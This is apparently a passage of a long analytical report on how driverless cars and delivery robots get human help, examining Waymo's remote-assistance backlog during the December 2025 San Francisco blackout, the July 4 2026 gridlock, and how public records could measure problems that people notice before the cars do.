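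Tallinn also provides a counterexample, in which police came across a delivery robot in the snow that no pedestrian had helped, according to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*. The robot freed itself just as an officer got out to see what he could do, and the police then stopped traffic so that it could cross. If the officer had been a few seconds faster, he would have appeared to rescue the robot. Some of the help that researchers observe may be just as unnecessary.

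*Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes a field study in which researchers placed a robot on and around a university campus and had it appear unsure of what to do. The robot seemed to act on its own, but a person secretly operated it, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. In 15.5 hours, the researchers recorded passers-by stepping in to help 29 times.

Passers-by helped less often on a busy path than at a quiet spot. They helped 14 times in 6.5 hours at the quiet spot, where about 7 people passed each minute, and 10 times in 5.5 hours on the busy path, where about 28 did. That is roughly one instance of help for every 200 passers-by at the quiet spot and one for every 930 on the busy path. People on their way to a train may be less willing to stop, or may assume that someone else will. But one helper is usually enough, so the rate per person would be lower in a crowd even if everyone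 were willing to help.

These figures may not apply to commercial robots. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes in its review of the field that experiments and field studies have mostly taken place in controlled settings, while companies' robots now operate on streets that researchers don't control. People near a university may also be unusually curious about a robot that appears confused.

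Dobrosovestnova has also questioned whether companies should benefit from this help. Her thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), lists a paper with Tim Reinboth that contrasts "helping-as-work" with "helping-as-care". In the work view, a person who digs out a robot is doing unpaid labor for a delivery company. In the care view, the person is being kind, and a company that offered payment would misunderstand why they helped. The two views can both describe the same act, but the work view is more convincing if a company comes to depend on the help, for example by sending robots out in heavy snow with too few staff to recover them.

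The company also learns less when people help without a request. If a passer-by frees a robot stuck at a curb before the robot contacts its operator, the company may see only a short delay and never learn that the curb was a problem. The next robot may then get stuck in the same place.

Some bystanders cannot push a stuck robot out of the way. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study involving people with mobility disabilities, notes that delivery robots face many of the same sidewalk obstacles as these people and can become obstacles themselves. It also cites research from a US city in which some people helped stuck robots and others ignored them. A wheelchair user who meets a stuck robot on a narrow sidewalk may be unable to move it or to get down the curb and around it. If nobody else stops to help, they need a phone number on the robot that someone will answer.

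## What happens when cars and people ask for help at the same time

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began asking remote staff to confirm that they could cross. By evening the staff could not keep up. Cars waited at junctions for answers, and people they blocked called the city, 911 or Waymo.

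### The afternoon and evening of December 20

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a Remote Assistance agent to check that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced this check early on as a precaution, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published the week of the blackout. The car stays at the dark junction until an agent replies, whereas with many other requests it keeps driving while it waits.

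In January 2026, Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's records, included in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), show trouble much earlier. SFMTA filed these comments with the commission on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline below combines both filings with two news reports. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes the first complaint to the city's 311 line. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages to Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive.

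| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the burning substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic and they have to move it |
| About 2:30 | Someone tells 311 about a Waymo standing at a dark light at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard |
| About 3:00 | 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's first responder hotline; Waymo, whose own buildings have lost power, starts returning cars to its depots |
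| About 5:00 | Requests from cars surge and answers slow |
| 5:28 | City staff call the hotline about a Waymo that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire in Chinatown |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service; city staff call again to ask when a field team will reach the ambulance |
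| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 | Mawakana texts the mayor that all locations are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Waymo's explanation, a surge at about 5 p.m., does not account for the events in the first three rows. Two cars were in the way within about 15 minutes of the fire call, when, by the company's account, its agents were answering normally. Those cars may have stopped for some other reason, or a few requests may already have been going unanswered. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that her staff had problems with the cars "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. People seem to have noticed a problem well before Waymo treated it as serious. At 4 p.m., the company was still telling reporters that it was serving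 the city and monitoring the situation.

It is also unclear whether the mayor prompted the suspension, which came nine minutes after his first text. Waymo attributed the decision to street conditions. The mayor said he had phoned Mawakana and asked the company to get its cars off the road at once, but the time of that call is not public.

### What the company and the city counted

Waymo at first refused to release its figures, citing trade secrets at a conference before the commission on January 9 (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later it disclosed them voluntarily. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area, and they had 1,593 stoppage events, meaning stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest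 somebody had to retrieve the car by hand.

These are events, not cars, and each car had almost two on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the March hearing, and several news reports made the same error. Waymo also warned that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that drove on after forty minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two.

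SFMTA found 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Calls to 311 reported 32 of the 42, and calls to 911 reported seven. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. In seven, a Waymo blocked a city transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is a long time for a dispatcher with a fire truck waiting. The dispatchers were also handling roughly 40% more 911 calls than on a normal day.

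### Two cars or four

Waymo told the commission it knew of two cars that first responders had "disengaged and manually moved" during the blackout. SFMTA found records of at least four incidents in which responders moved a stuck driverless car, and thought the real number was higher because crews had more urgent work than recording each incident.

Waymo's spokesperson gave the same figure of two in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), more than two weeks after the city's filing, so a late correction doesn't explain the difference. He said Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks handled another 62 retrievals.

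Waymo and SFMTA probably counted different things. Waymo counted only cars that were switched out of automated driving and then moved by a responder, while SFMTA counted any relocation. According to SFMTA's filing, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone, and take over the car only if staff cannot move it remotely. A car might therefore count as relocated in the city's records but not in Waymo's if a firefighter waved it on, an agent moved it at the firefighter's request, or a crew pushed it out of the way.

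It seems quite likely that crews pushed some cars out of the way on a night when the hotline was overloaded. A responder normally needs an employee's consent to drive a Waymo, so the company should know about every car that responders drove away, but it might not know about a car that a crew pushed to the curb while a dispatcher was on hold.

Smaller differences may also matter. The city counted until midnight and Waymo until 11 p.m., and the city's figure covers all driverless cars, though Waymo had by far the most. Someone could probably settle the question in an afternoon by matching the city's four records against Waymo's position logs.

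### How a small excess becomes a long wait

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars sent or how long they waited. A hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue of requests can grow.

Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they clear 140 a minute. If the cars send 160 requests a minute for an hour, only about 14% more than the agents can handle, the queue grows by 20 a minute. At the end of the hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and the last one waits 1,200 ÷ 140, or about 8.6 minutes.

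After 14 minutes, 280 requests are in the queue and the wait passes two minutes. From then on, every car that stands still until an agent replies produces a stoppage event.

Small changes to the example make a large difference.

| Change | Requests cleared per minute | Queue after an hour | Wait for the last request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |
| Each answer takes 35 seconds | 120 | 2,400 | 20 minutes |
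| Five agents leave to answer phones | 130 | 1,800 | 13.8 minutes |
| Ten more agents join | 160 | 0 | None |
| Cars send one request in eight fewer | 140 | 0 | None |

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fell to 100 a minute after the first hour, the agents would shorten the queue by 40 requests a minute and need another half hour to clear it. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides also leaves the cars on the street, and each one still has to park or cross more dark junctions to reach a depot.

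A real queue would grow more slowly than the one in this example, because a car waiting at one junction can't send a request from the next.

It also exaggerates the likely number of requests. At 160 a minute, the cars would send 9,600 in an hour, but Waymo said they crossed a little over 7,000 dark traffic lights that whole day. Even if every crossing had needed an agent and all had happened within the same hour, that would be about 117 requests a minute, which 70 agents working at this speed could handle. The total number of agents was therefore probably not the bottleneck. Some would have been busy with other cities, and only some may have been able to answer these requests, because Waymo certifies its agents for particular types.

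Each answer may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds. In the days after the blackout, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their phone connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, saying that the outage had affected local connectivity and delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, the company mentions only the number of requests. If poor connections caused much of the delay, hiring more agents would have helped less than the table suggests.

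Help takes longer when cars block each other. Bryant Walker Smith wrote for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking other robotaxis, and that staff might have to free particular cars first. An agent who answers the third car in a line can't get it moving until the cars ahead have moved.

### Whether the hotline and the cars share staff

Waymo has not explained publicly whether the employees who answer first responders also answer the cars. They probably overlap at least in part.

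Waymo counts the Event Response Team, which deals with first responders, among its roughly 70 Remote Assistance agents, so it could move people between that work and helping cars.

The March 2 hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors provides the closest thing to direct evidence. According to SFCTA's summary, Waymo's representatives said the surge in remote assistance requests delayed responses to both the cars and the hotline. If the hotline had staff who handled only its calls, more requests from cars would not by themselves have slowed it.

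However, the surge could have affected the hotline indirectly. When a car is stuck in front of an ambulance, the Event Response Team has to talk to the crew and perhaps arrange a tow. That work might have overloaded the team even if it answered no questions about dark traffic lights. SFCTA's one-sentence paraphrase fits either explanation. The summary also mentions training for "emergency hotline dispatchers", which suggests a dedicated job.

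Rider support is a separate team from the staff who advise the cars. There seem to be no figures for how long riders waited that night, but even a rider who got through at once would have reached someone who could not advise the car. The staff who could were already behind on requests from the cars.

### Why the second channel jams when the first one does

A hotline is supposed to be a backup, and a backup is most useful if it fails at different times from the main system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents fall badly behind on requests from cars in 1% of hours, and that the hotline is jammed in 1% of hours. Both would happen together in one hour in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but in one hour in 100 if they always coincided.

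December 20 was much closer to the second case, and separate staff would not have fully prevented it. People have no reason to call about a car that gets its answer in ten seconds, but if it waits ten minutes in a junction, the bus driver behind it, a resident and a 911 dispatcher may all call. The hotline is therefore busiest when the agents have already fallen behind, so a quick answer on an ordinary day is poor evidence of how it will perform in a blackout.

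Using the same staff to help both cars and people makes this worse. In the example above, an agent who spends five minutes on the phone could have answered ten cars in that time. Some of those cars then stand still for longer, and a few of them lead to another call.

The calls are still worth answering, because a caller may know something that the car's request doesn't show. The dispatcher who called about the Waymo on Grant Avenue knew that firefighters needed to get past it. The car had probably sent its own request, but an agent may have seen only another car at a dark traffic light. Because the hotline was jammed too, Waymo was slower to learn which cars it most needed to move.

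The mayor's texts bypassed the hotline queue. While a dispatcher was on hold about Grant Avenue, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive, apparently about the same fire, and got a thumbs-up in reply. Carroll said the mayor had reached the company's leadership "pretty immediately". Something similar had happened on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

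Messaging Mawakana directly worked for the mayor because almost nobody else could do it. The mayor sent her five messages in three hours. If every dispatcher had had her number, their messages would soon have had to wait in a queue too.

### What Waymo changed

At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He and Chinmay Jain, a product director, described several changes, some of which Waymo had already listed in its January filing.

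#### Fewer requests

The most promising change reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there expect dark traffic lights. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" when they meet one. In the example, cutting one request in eight was enough to eliminate the queue. The change would also help the hotline by preventing the calls that stuck cars cause.

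Letting the cars go ahead without asking removes a human check that Waymo had thought worth having. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Mass Transit that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had been able to go without that check. The 7,000 successful crossings give his argument some support. But the cars that asked for help may have been at harder junctions, so the success of those that didn't ask doesn't show that the others could have gone ahead safely.

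Marking a region also helps only with dark traffic lights, and only if Waymo marks it promptly and the message reaches the cars. A mass stoppage with another cause would still produce a queue.

#### Earlier warning

Waymo has set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. In the example, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute, so acting ten minutes sooner would leave 200 fewer waiting.

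On December 20, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. An alert might have shortened that time, but Waymo already had some warning from the power loss at its own buildings and three hours of calls from dispatchers. Cooper told the supervisors that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That is a reasonable aim, since a passenger dropped off on a blacked-out street may be worse off. An alert would have led Waymo to consider canceling trips sooner, but the decision would have been just as hard.

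#### Triage

Waymo said it had created a triage system to put the most serious problems first. This could greatly reduce the harm, even though it doesn't clear the queue any faster. If 24 of the 1,200 waiting cars were blocking emergency vehicles, the agents could start on all 24 within half a minute, and the wait for the other cars would barely increase.

The staff first have to know which 24. A car that detects a siren could mark its own request as urgent, but Waymo doesn't seem to have described such a feature. Without it, dispatchers and crews have to supply the information, so triage depends on how well the hotline works.

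It could also come from the fire department's "avoid the area" messages. The city sent two about the Chinatown fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue. At the hearing, city officials asked Waymo to connect the messages directly to its software, but Cooper would not commit to doing so. Since July, state law has required companies to act on such messages within two minutes.

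#### Training and staffing

More training for hotline staff seems the least effective of the changes. Dispatchers wait on hold because no employee is free, and even a well-trained employee can take only one call at a time. Training may still shorten calls and prevent mistakes.

Extra staff would help with any kind of surge. Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. The company also declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when capacity would increase. Jain said Waymo can already increase the number of remote assistants as demand grows, but it evidently did not do so fast enough in December. In the example, waits pass two minutes within a quarter of an hour, and few people can be called in from home and working by then.

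California's 30-second rule for answering calls, in force since July 1, gives Waymo a strong reason to keep its hotline staffed during the next surge. The company could comply by moving agents from helping cars to answering the hotline. Dispatchers would then get a quick answer, but more cars would be stuck, which would lead to more calls.

### July 4, 2026

Three days after the rule took effect, Waymo's cars jammed part of San Francisco again. More than 100,000 people had come to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Waymos stood in rows in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and some ran out of battery.

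The number of stuck cars is uncertain. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put it at around a dozen. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens overall, though one witness saw about 20. A photograph caption in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) describes more than 30 in a single parking area. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" vehicles. All of these counts are far below the 829 cars in the December blackout area, but that figure includes every car that passed through, stuck or not.

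Waymo was only one of the causes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Uber told the city two-thirds of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 p.m. Uber competes with Waymo and blamed it for blocking key roads. Uber's figure shows that human drivers were stuck too, but not who was holding up whom. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

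The changes Waymo made after December were mostly irrelevant to this jam. No blackout had knocked out the traffic lights, so there was no region to mark and there were no requests about dead signals to trigger an alert. An agent's advice can't get a car through a solid line of traffic or recharge its battery. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a few dozen assistants still cannot free 100 cars that all get stuck at once.

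He also pointed to the phone network, which many people in the area said they had lost. A car without a connection can't request help, its passenger may be unable to reach support through the app or the screen, and a police officer who scans the QR code on the window may get nothing. More staff can't fix this, because a network outage can affect all these channels at once. It is not clear how many Waymos lost their connections that night.

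Manual override, the last resort, may also have failed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the mayor's letter to California's transportation secretary, which said that according to reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". The news coverage doesn't explain what went wrong. Since a responder needs an employee's approval to drive a Waymo away, a dead phone or a busy line could have prevented the override. A mechanical or software fault is also possible, and would be more worrying.

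Communication with the city seems to have improved. In December, the mayor had to ask by text whether the cars were off the roads. On July 4, a Waymo employee was in the Emergency Operations Center, so officials could talk to the company without calling the hotline, and the coverage mentions no long holds. But knowing about the stuck cars was not enough to get them moving.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo replied to the mayor's letter by listing large events it had served successfully, including the Super Bowl and World Cup games. Those events show that crowds alone need not overwhelm the fleet, but they are weak evidence of how Waymo handles a surge in help requests, because they may not have caused one. Comparing July 4 properly with December would require the number of stoppage events on July 4 and the time it took to answer each hotline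 call, and neither seems to be public.

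## How much help depends on people noticing first

The blackout and the July 4 jam were unusual, so they don't show what share of the help robotaxis get on an ordinary day starts with a person's report. Calculating that share requires knowing how many requests the cars send and how many problems people report before the operator's systems flag them. Companies keep the first number secret, and public records mix the reports needed for the second with other complaints.

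### The request rates that companies withhold

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often a human's input changes what the vehicle was going to do. All seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office wrote from their replies. In response to follow-up questions, several companies gave more detail about signal delays, but not about request rates.

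Their reasons for withholding the figures varied. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" at Aurora, and described operational details as proprietary. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla did not address the question in its letter, but mentioned trade secrets at the end. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Motional and Zoox gave no reason, though Motional disclosed how its mix of requests had changed.

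Waymo made the fullest argument. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, partly because the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers. He also called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how Waymo's engineering and expansion were progressing.

McNamara is right that a raw count is a poor measure of driving, since a car that asks for advice as a precaution would look worse than one that carries on into a closed street. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, which would have addressed much of this objection. McNamara also cited the falling number of requests per mile as a sign of improvement, so he evidently thinks the rate is informative. May Mobility's point about comparability is fair too, but regulators could fix that by setting a common definition.

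The companies do seem to have the data. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service if the staff have too much work. May Mobility keeps a database of its remote interactions.

Senator Markey's office argues that the rate at which cars request help would show how autonomous they are. That rate would be useful, but it would not show who notices problems, and none of Markey's 14 questions asked how often riders, police or bystanders had reported them. A company could publish every request its cars sent and still leave out Terry Pickering's five phone calls about Waymos standing in his street.

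### What California's reports record

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) was partly a response to cars that blocked traffic, transit and emergency crews. San Francisco's agencies had complained that the earlier rules left "large gaps" in what regulators and the public knew, according to comments from SFMTA. The decision introduced the stoppage event and required companies to report each one lasting two minutes or more in passenger service.

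Each entry must include the car's identification number, where and when it stopped, and when the stop ended. It also shows whether the car was blocking something important, such as a fire station or a bus stop, whether a passenger was aboard, and how the stop ended. If staff had to go to the car, the company adds when it sent them and when they arrived.

None of the required fields covers who first reported the problem or when. Suppose a car stops at 2:10 p.m. and the company sends a crew at 2:31. The entry would be the same whether an agent spent those 21 minutes trying to guide the car out, the car's request waited in a queue, or nobody at the company knew until a bus driver called at 2:30.

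The entry shows who removed the car, but that person may not have been the first to notice it. In Austin, bystanders spotted the stuck Waymo before an officer arrived and drove it away.

These reports do not cover moving cars. A taxi drivers' group asked the California Public Utilities Commission to collect reports of erratic driving as well, but the commission adopted a definition that requires a complete stop. Neither Mike Johns's circling car nor Elliot Slade's car in the closed freeway lane would have counted.

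Those rides could still appear in separate reports on complaints. For each complaint, companies must list its type, such as safety or lane blocking, the car's identification number, and the time and place of the incident. The commission's staff could therefore match complaints with stoppage events. A match would show that somebody complained about a particular stop, but not whether they did so before the car sent a request, because companies must report when the incident happened, not when the complaint arrived. The staff can add fields without a new vote by the commissioners, so they could also ask for the time each complaint arrived.

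Companies also have to report some fleet-wide totals for stops of 30 seconds or more, including how many cars somebody had to remove and what percentage of the stops required a removal. Dividing the number of removals by that percentage gives the approximate number of stops. For example, a company that reported 20 removals and a rate of 0.5% would have had about 4,000 stops.

The public may not be able to make even this calculation. Waymo claims that its stoppage data is confidential, and it said it was not waiving that claim when it released its blackout figures. An April 2024 version of the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists public reports with fields redacted while officials reviewed such claims. Platform Aeronaut, a website whose list of the filings runs into 2026, warns that companies may redact entire tables of numbers.

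California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now collects its own reports on immobilized cars. Its new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the first quarterly reports on commercial services were due by September 30. A company has to report an immobilization after "receipt of notice" of it, so it should know when it found out, but it apparently doesn't have to report the time or who gave the notice.

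These reports could still influence how companies behave. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying for its first commercial permit for driverless cars must report its immobilizations from the previous 12 months. That gives the company a reason to prevent immobilizations, and perhaps to interpret the definition narrowly.

### What other records count and miss

#### Complaints to the company

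Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 13.0 complaints per 100,000 completed Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. Riders requested 3.9 million trips and Waymo completed 95.5% of them, so there were roughly 480 complaints, or about five a day.

Some of these complaints probably had nothing to do with a car in trouble, since the commission's categories include customer service. Others may have arrived days after the incident. The figure also leaves out people who called the city or nobody at all, and it may leave out riders who pressed the support button and got a satisfactory answer. It therefore can't be used as a count of problems that people noticed first.

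#### City logs

Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, staff compile it from calls to 311 and information from other city departments, and update it on Mondays. The dashboard showed 31 incidents in 2026 when the Dallas Observer (2026) reported on it partway through the year. Two involved cars that failed to stop for a school bus's stop arm.

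City staff do not validate the reports, so the total can include mistakes. It also excludes incidents that people only posted on social media, and would miss a call made directly to the company unless someone also told the city. Austin tells residents on its page that they can contact the operator directly, so the log probably misses some of the requests that would be most useful here.

A car may have detected a problem that appears in a city's log. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Since Waymo's assistants respond to requests, the car had presumably requested help, but a witness would have seen only a car driving past a stop sign.

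San Francisco's agencies counted incidents in more detail for the blackout, recording 42 that day and six on the previous Saturday. At six a day, the city would record about 2,200 incidents a year. Austin's much lower total may partly reflect its smaller fleet, but the two cities probably also differ in how they collect reports and what they count as an incident, so adding their totals together or ranking the cities by them would be a mistake.

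#### Calls to and from first responders

Dispatch records are more useful for showing who noticed first, because they usually include the time of each call. They can still overcount problems if several people call about one car, or undercount them if busy crews record nothing.

The bigger difficulty is that in many cases the company notices a sleeping rider and calls 911 itself, so Austin's 99 calls about sleeping riders don't show how many problems people noticed first. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. That change would shorten a city's log even if the cars had become no better at detecting trouble.

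In July 2026, the head of the federal road safety agency wrote that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to The Star. This supports the cities' complaints that such incidents are not isolated. However, a pattern doesn't show how often the incidents happen, and the statement doesn't distinguish cars that had already requested help from those that had not.

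#### Crash reports

The federal reporting order covers collisions that cause injury or property damage if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. According to Government Technology, Waymo reported 60 crashes in Austin from June 2025 to mid-February 2026.

Crash reports include too many cases that don't help show who noticed a problem first. Waymo's cars are designed to alert staff to a collision almost immediately, and some crashes are entirely another driver's fault. The reports also omit near misses and cases where a car blocks a junction for an hour without touching anything. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

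Written crash descriptions might still contain a few useful cases, such as a light scrape that the car missed and another driver reported. Waymo and Zoox let the federal agency publish their descriptions, but Tesla redacts its own.

#### Videos and news reports

CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo, according to Maxwell. A collection like this can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to include on a reporting form. It can't show how common they are, because people are more likely to film a car driving through a flood than one stopped at the curb. A dramatic incident could also be counted more than once if it appears in a video, a complaint and a lawsuit.

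The well-known video of the Austin shooting shows only one Waymo blocking an ambulance, but according to the headline of a local news report that Maxwell links to, officials said five Waymos blocked first responders.

Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely true, and it matters for judging how dangerous the service is, but it doesn't show who noticed the problems that did occur.

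### The choice of denominator

The share of help that begins with a person depends heavily on what counts as help. Companies and cities had a similar disagreement about what to report before the commission's 2024 decision. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stopped cars that somebody had to retrieve, while San Francisco thought reports of every request for remote assistance could be useful. The commission settled on long stops, a category between the two.

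In a hypothetical week, a company's cars send 9,900 requests, and people are the first to raise another 100 problems. Nine in ten of the cars' requests resolve themselves before an agent answers, leaving 990.

| What counts | Total | A person raised it first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Requests that staff answered | 1,090 | 100 | 9% |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 500 | 60 | 12% |
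| Cases that needed somebody on site | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A company could truthfully use the first row to say that people's reports hardly matter, and a city could use the last to say that it notices half the problems for the company. The second row seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "help", because it leaves out questions the car answered on its own. The third leaves out 40 of the 100 problems that people raised. Some of those may be the most dangerous, since a car driving on the wrong side of the road hasn't stopped.

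The blackout shows how much this choice matters. The city's 42 incidents equaled about 3% of Waymo's long stops that day, but roughly two-thirds of the cars that somebody had to retrieve. The city's records don't show which cars had already sent a request, so neither figure is the share of problems that people noticed first.

A rough guess is possible for the first row. Waymo's 70 agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they spent only 5% of that time answering cars, which is probably far too low, and took a minute per request, they would answer about 35,000 requests a week. At the Californian rate of 13 complaints per 100,000 trips, 400,000 weekly trips would produce 52 complaints, equal to about 0.15% of those requests. Even if people noticed ten times as many problems as they complained about, their share would be about 1.5%.

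So people very probably start a small share of all help requests at Waymo. There is no similar way to estimate the last row, which matters most to a fire crew, because no public source links retrievals to the first report of each problem.

### Estimating the problems that nobody recorded

All these shares leave out problems that neither a car nor a person reported. Capture–recapture estimation, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can also use two lists of problems to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

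Suppose that in one month cars flag 200 problems and people report 50, and that 40 problems are on both lists. The cars therefore flagged 40 of the 50 problems that people reported, or 80%. If they also flagged 80% of all problems, the total is 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250. The usual formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap, which gives the same answer:

200 × 50 ÷ 40 = 250

The two lists together contain 200 + 50 − 40 = 210 different problems, so about 40 went unseen.

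This calculation assumes that cars are just as likely to flag a problem that people report as one that people don't, which is probably wrong for driverless cars. When a car stops across a busy junction, its software can easily detect the problem because the car isn't moving, and other drivers can't easily ignore it. When a car drives slightly too close to a cyclist on an empty street, the software and other drivers may both miss it. The next table divides the same two lists into conspicuous and quiet problems, again with invented numbers.

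| Kind of problem | True number | Cars flag | People report | On both lists | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 150 | 130 | 45 | 39 | 14 |
| Quiet | 350 | 70 | 5 | 1 | 276 |
| All | 500 | 200 | 50 | 40 | 290 |

The formula still gives 250 problems, but the true number is 500, so 290 went unseen rather than the 40 the formula implies. People's reports are a poor test of the cars here because 45 of the 50 concern conspicuous problems, which the cars are good at flagging. The cars caught 80% of the problems people reported but only 40% of all problems.

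Estimating each kind separately fixes this example. The conspicuous problems come to 130 × 45 ÷ 39 = 150, and the quiet ones to 70 × 5 ÷ 1 = 350. In practice, the second estimate would be nearly useless because it depends on a single problem that happened to be on both lists. If two problems had been on both, the estimate would have halved to 175. The method also can't count problems that had no chance of appearing on either list.

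The estimate also falls when cars' requests for help are answered slowly and rises when they are answered quickly, because a slow answer gives people time to report the same car, which increases the overlap.

Poor matching also makes the estimate too high. If a caller gives no license plate, an analyst may not match the call to the car's own request. If the analyst missed 10 of the 40 matches, the formula would give 200 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 333. Mistaken reports raise the estimate too, since they add to one list without matching anything on the other. The cars' list also needs checking, because Waymo's cars send some requests when nothing is wrong.

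The difference between conspicuous and quiet problems seems likely to cause the largest of these errors, so an estimate from real data would probably be too low. The estimate would be more reliable as a sign that many problems go unseen than as a count of them.

### Who was first

Even perfect lists would not show how many problems the cars missed. In the example, the 10 problems that only people reported clearly count as missed. The other 40 that people reported are also on the cars' list, and each counts as missed only if a person reported it first.

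People were first to raise between 10 and 50 of the 210 known problems, or about 5% to 24%. The low end applies if the car was first whenever both a car and a person raised the problem, and the high end applies if the person was always first in those cases. Narrowing this range requires the time of each car's flag and each person's report.

An analyst has to time each report by when it reached the company. Suppose a resident calls 311 about a stuck car at 2:11 p.m., the car sends a request at 2:12, and the city passes on the complaint the following week. The resident noticed the problem before the car sent its request, but the company learned of it from the car. If the resident had called the company at 2:11 and got through at once, the company would have learned of it from a person. A one-minute difference between the clocks that recorded the call and the request could reverse their order,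 so the analyst would also need to know how closely those clocks agreed.

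## Who should have to notice a stuck car and move it

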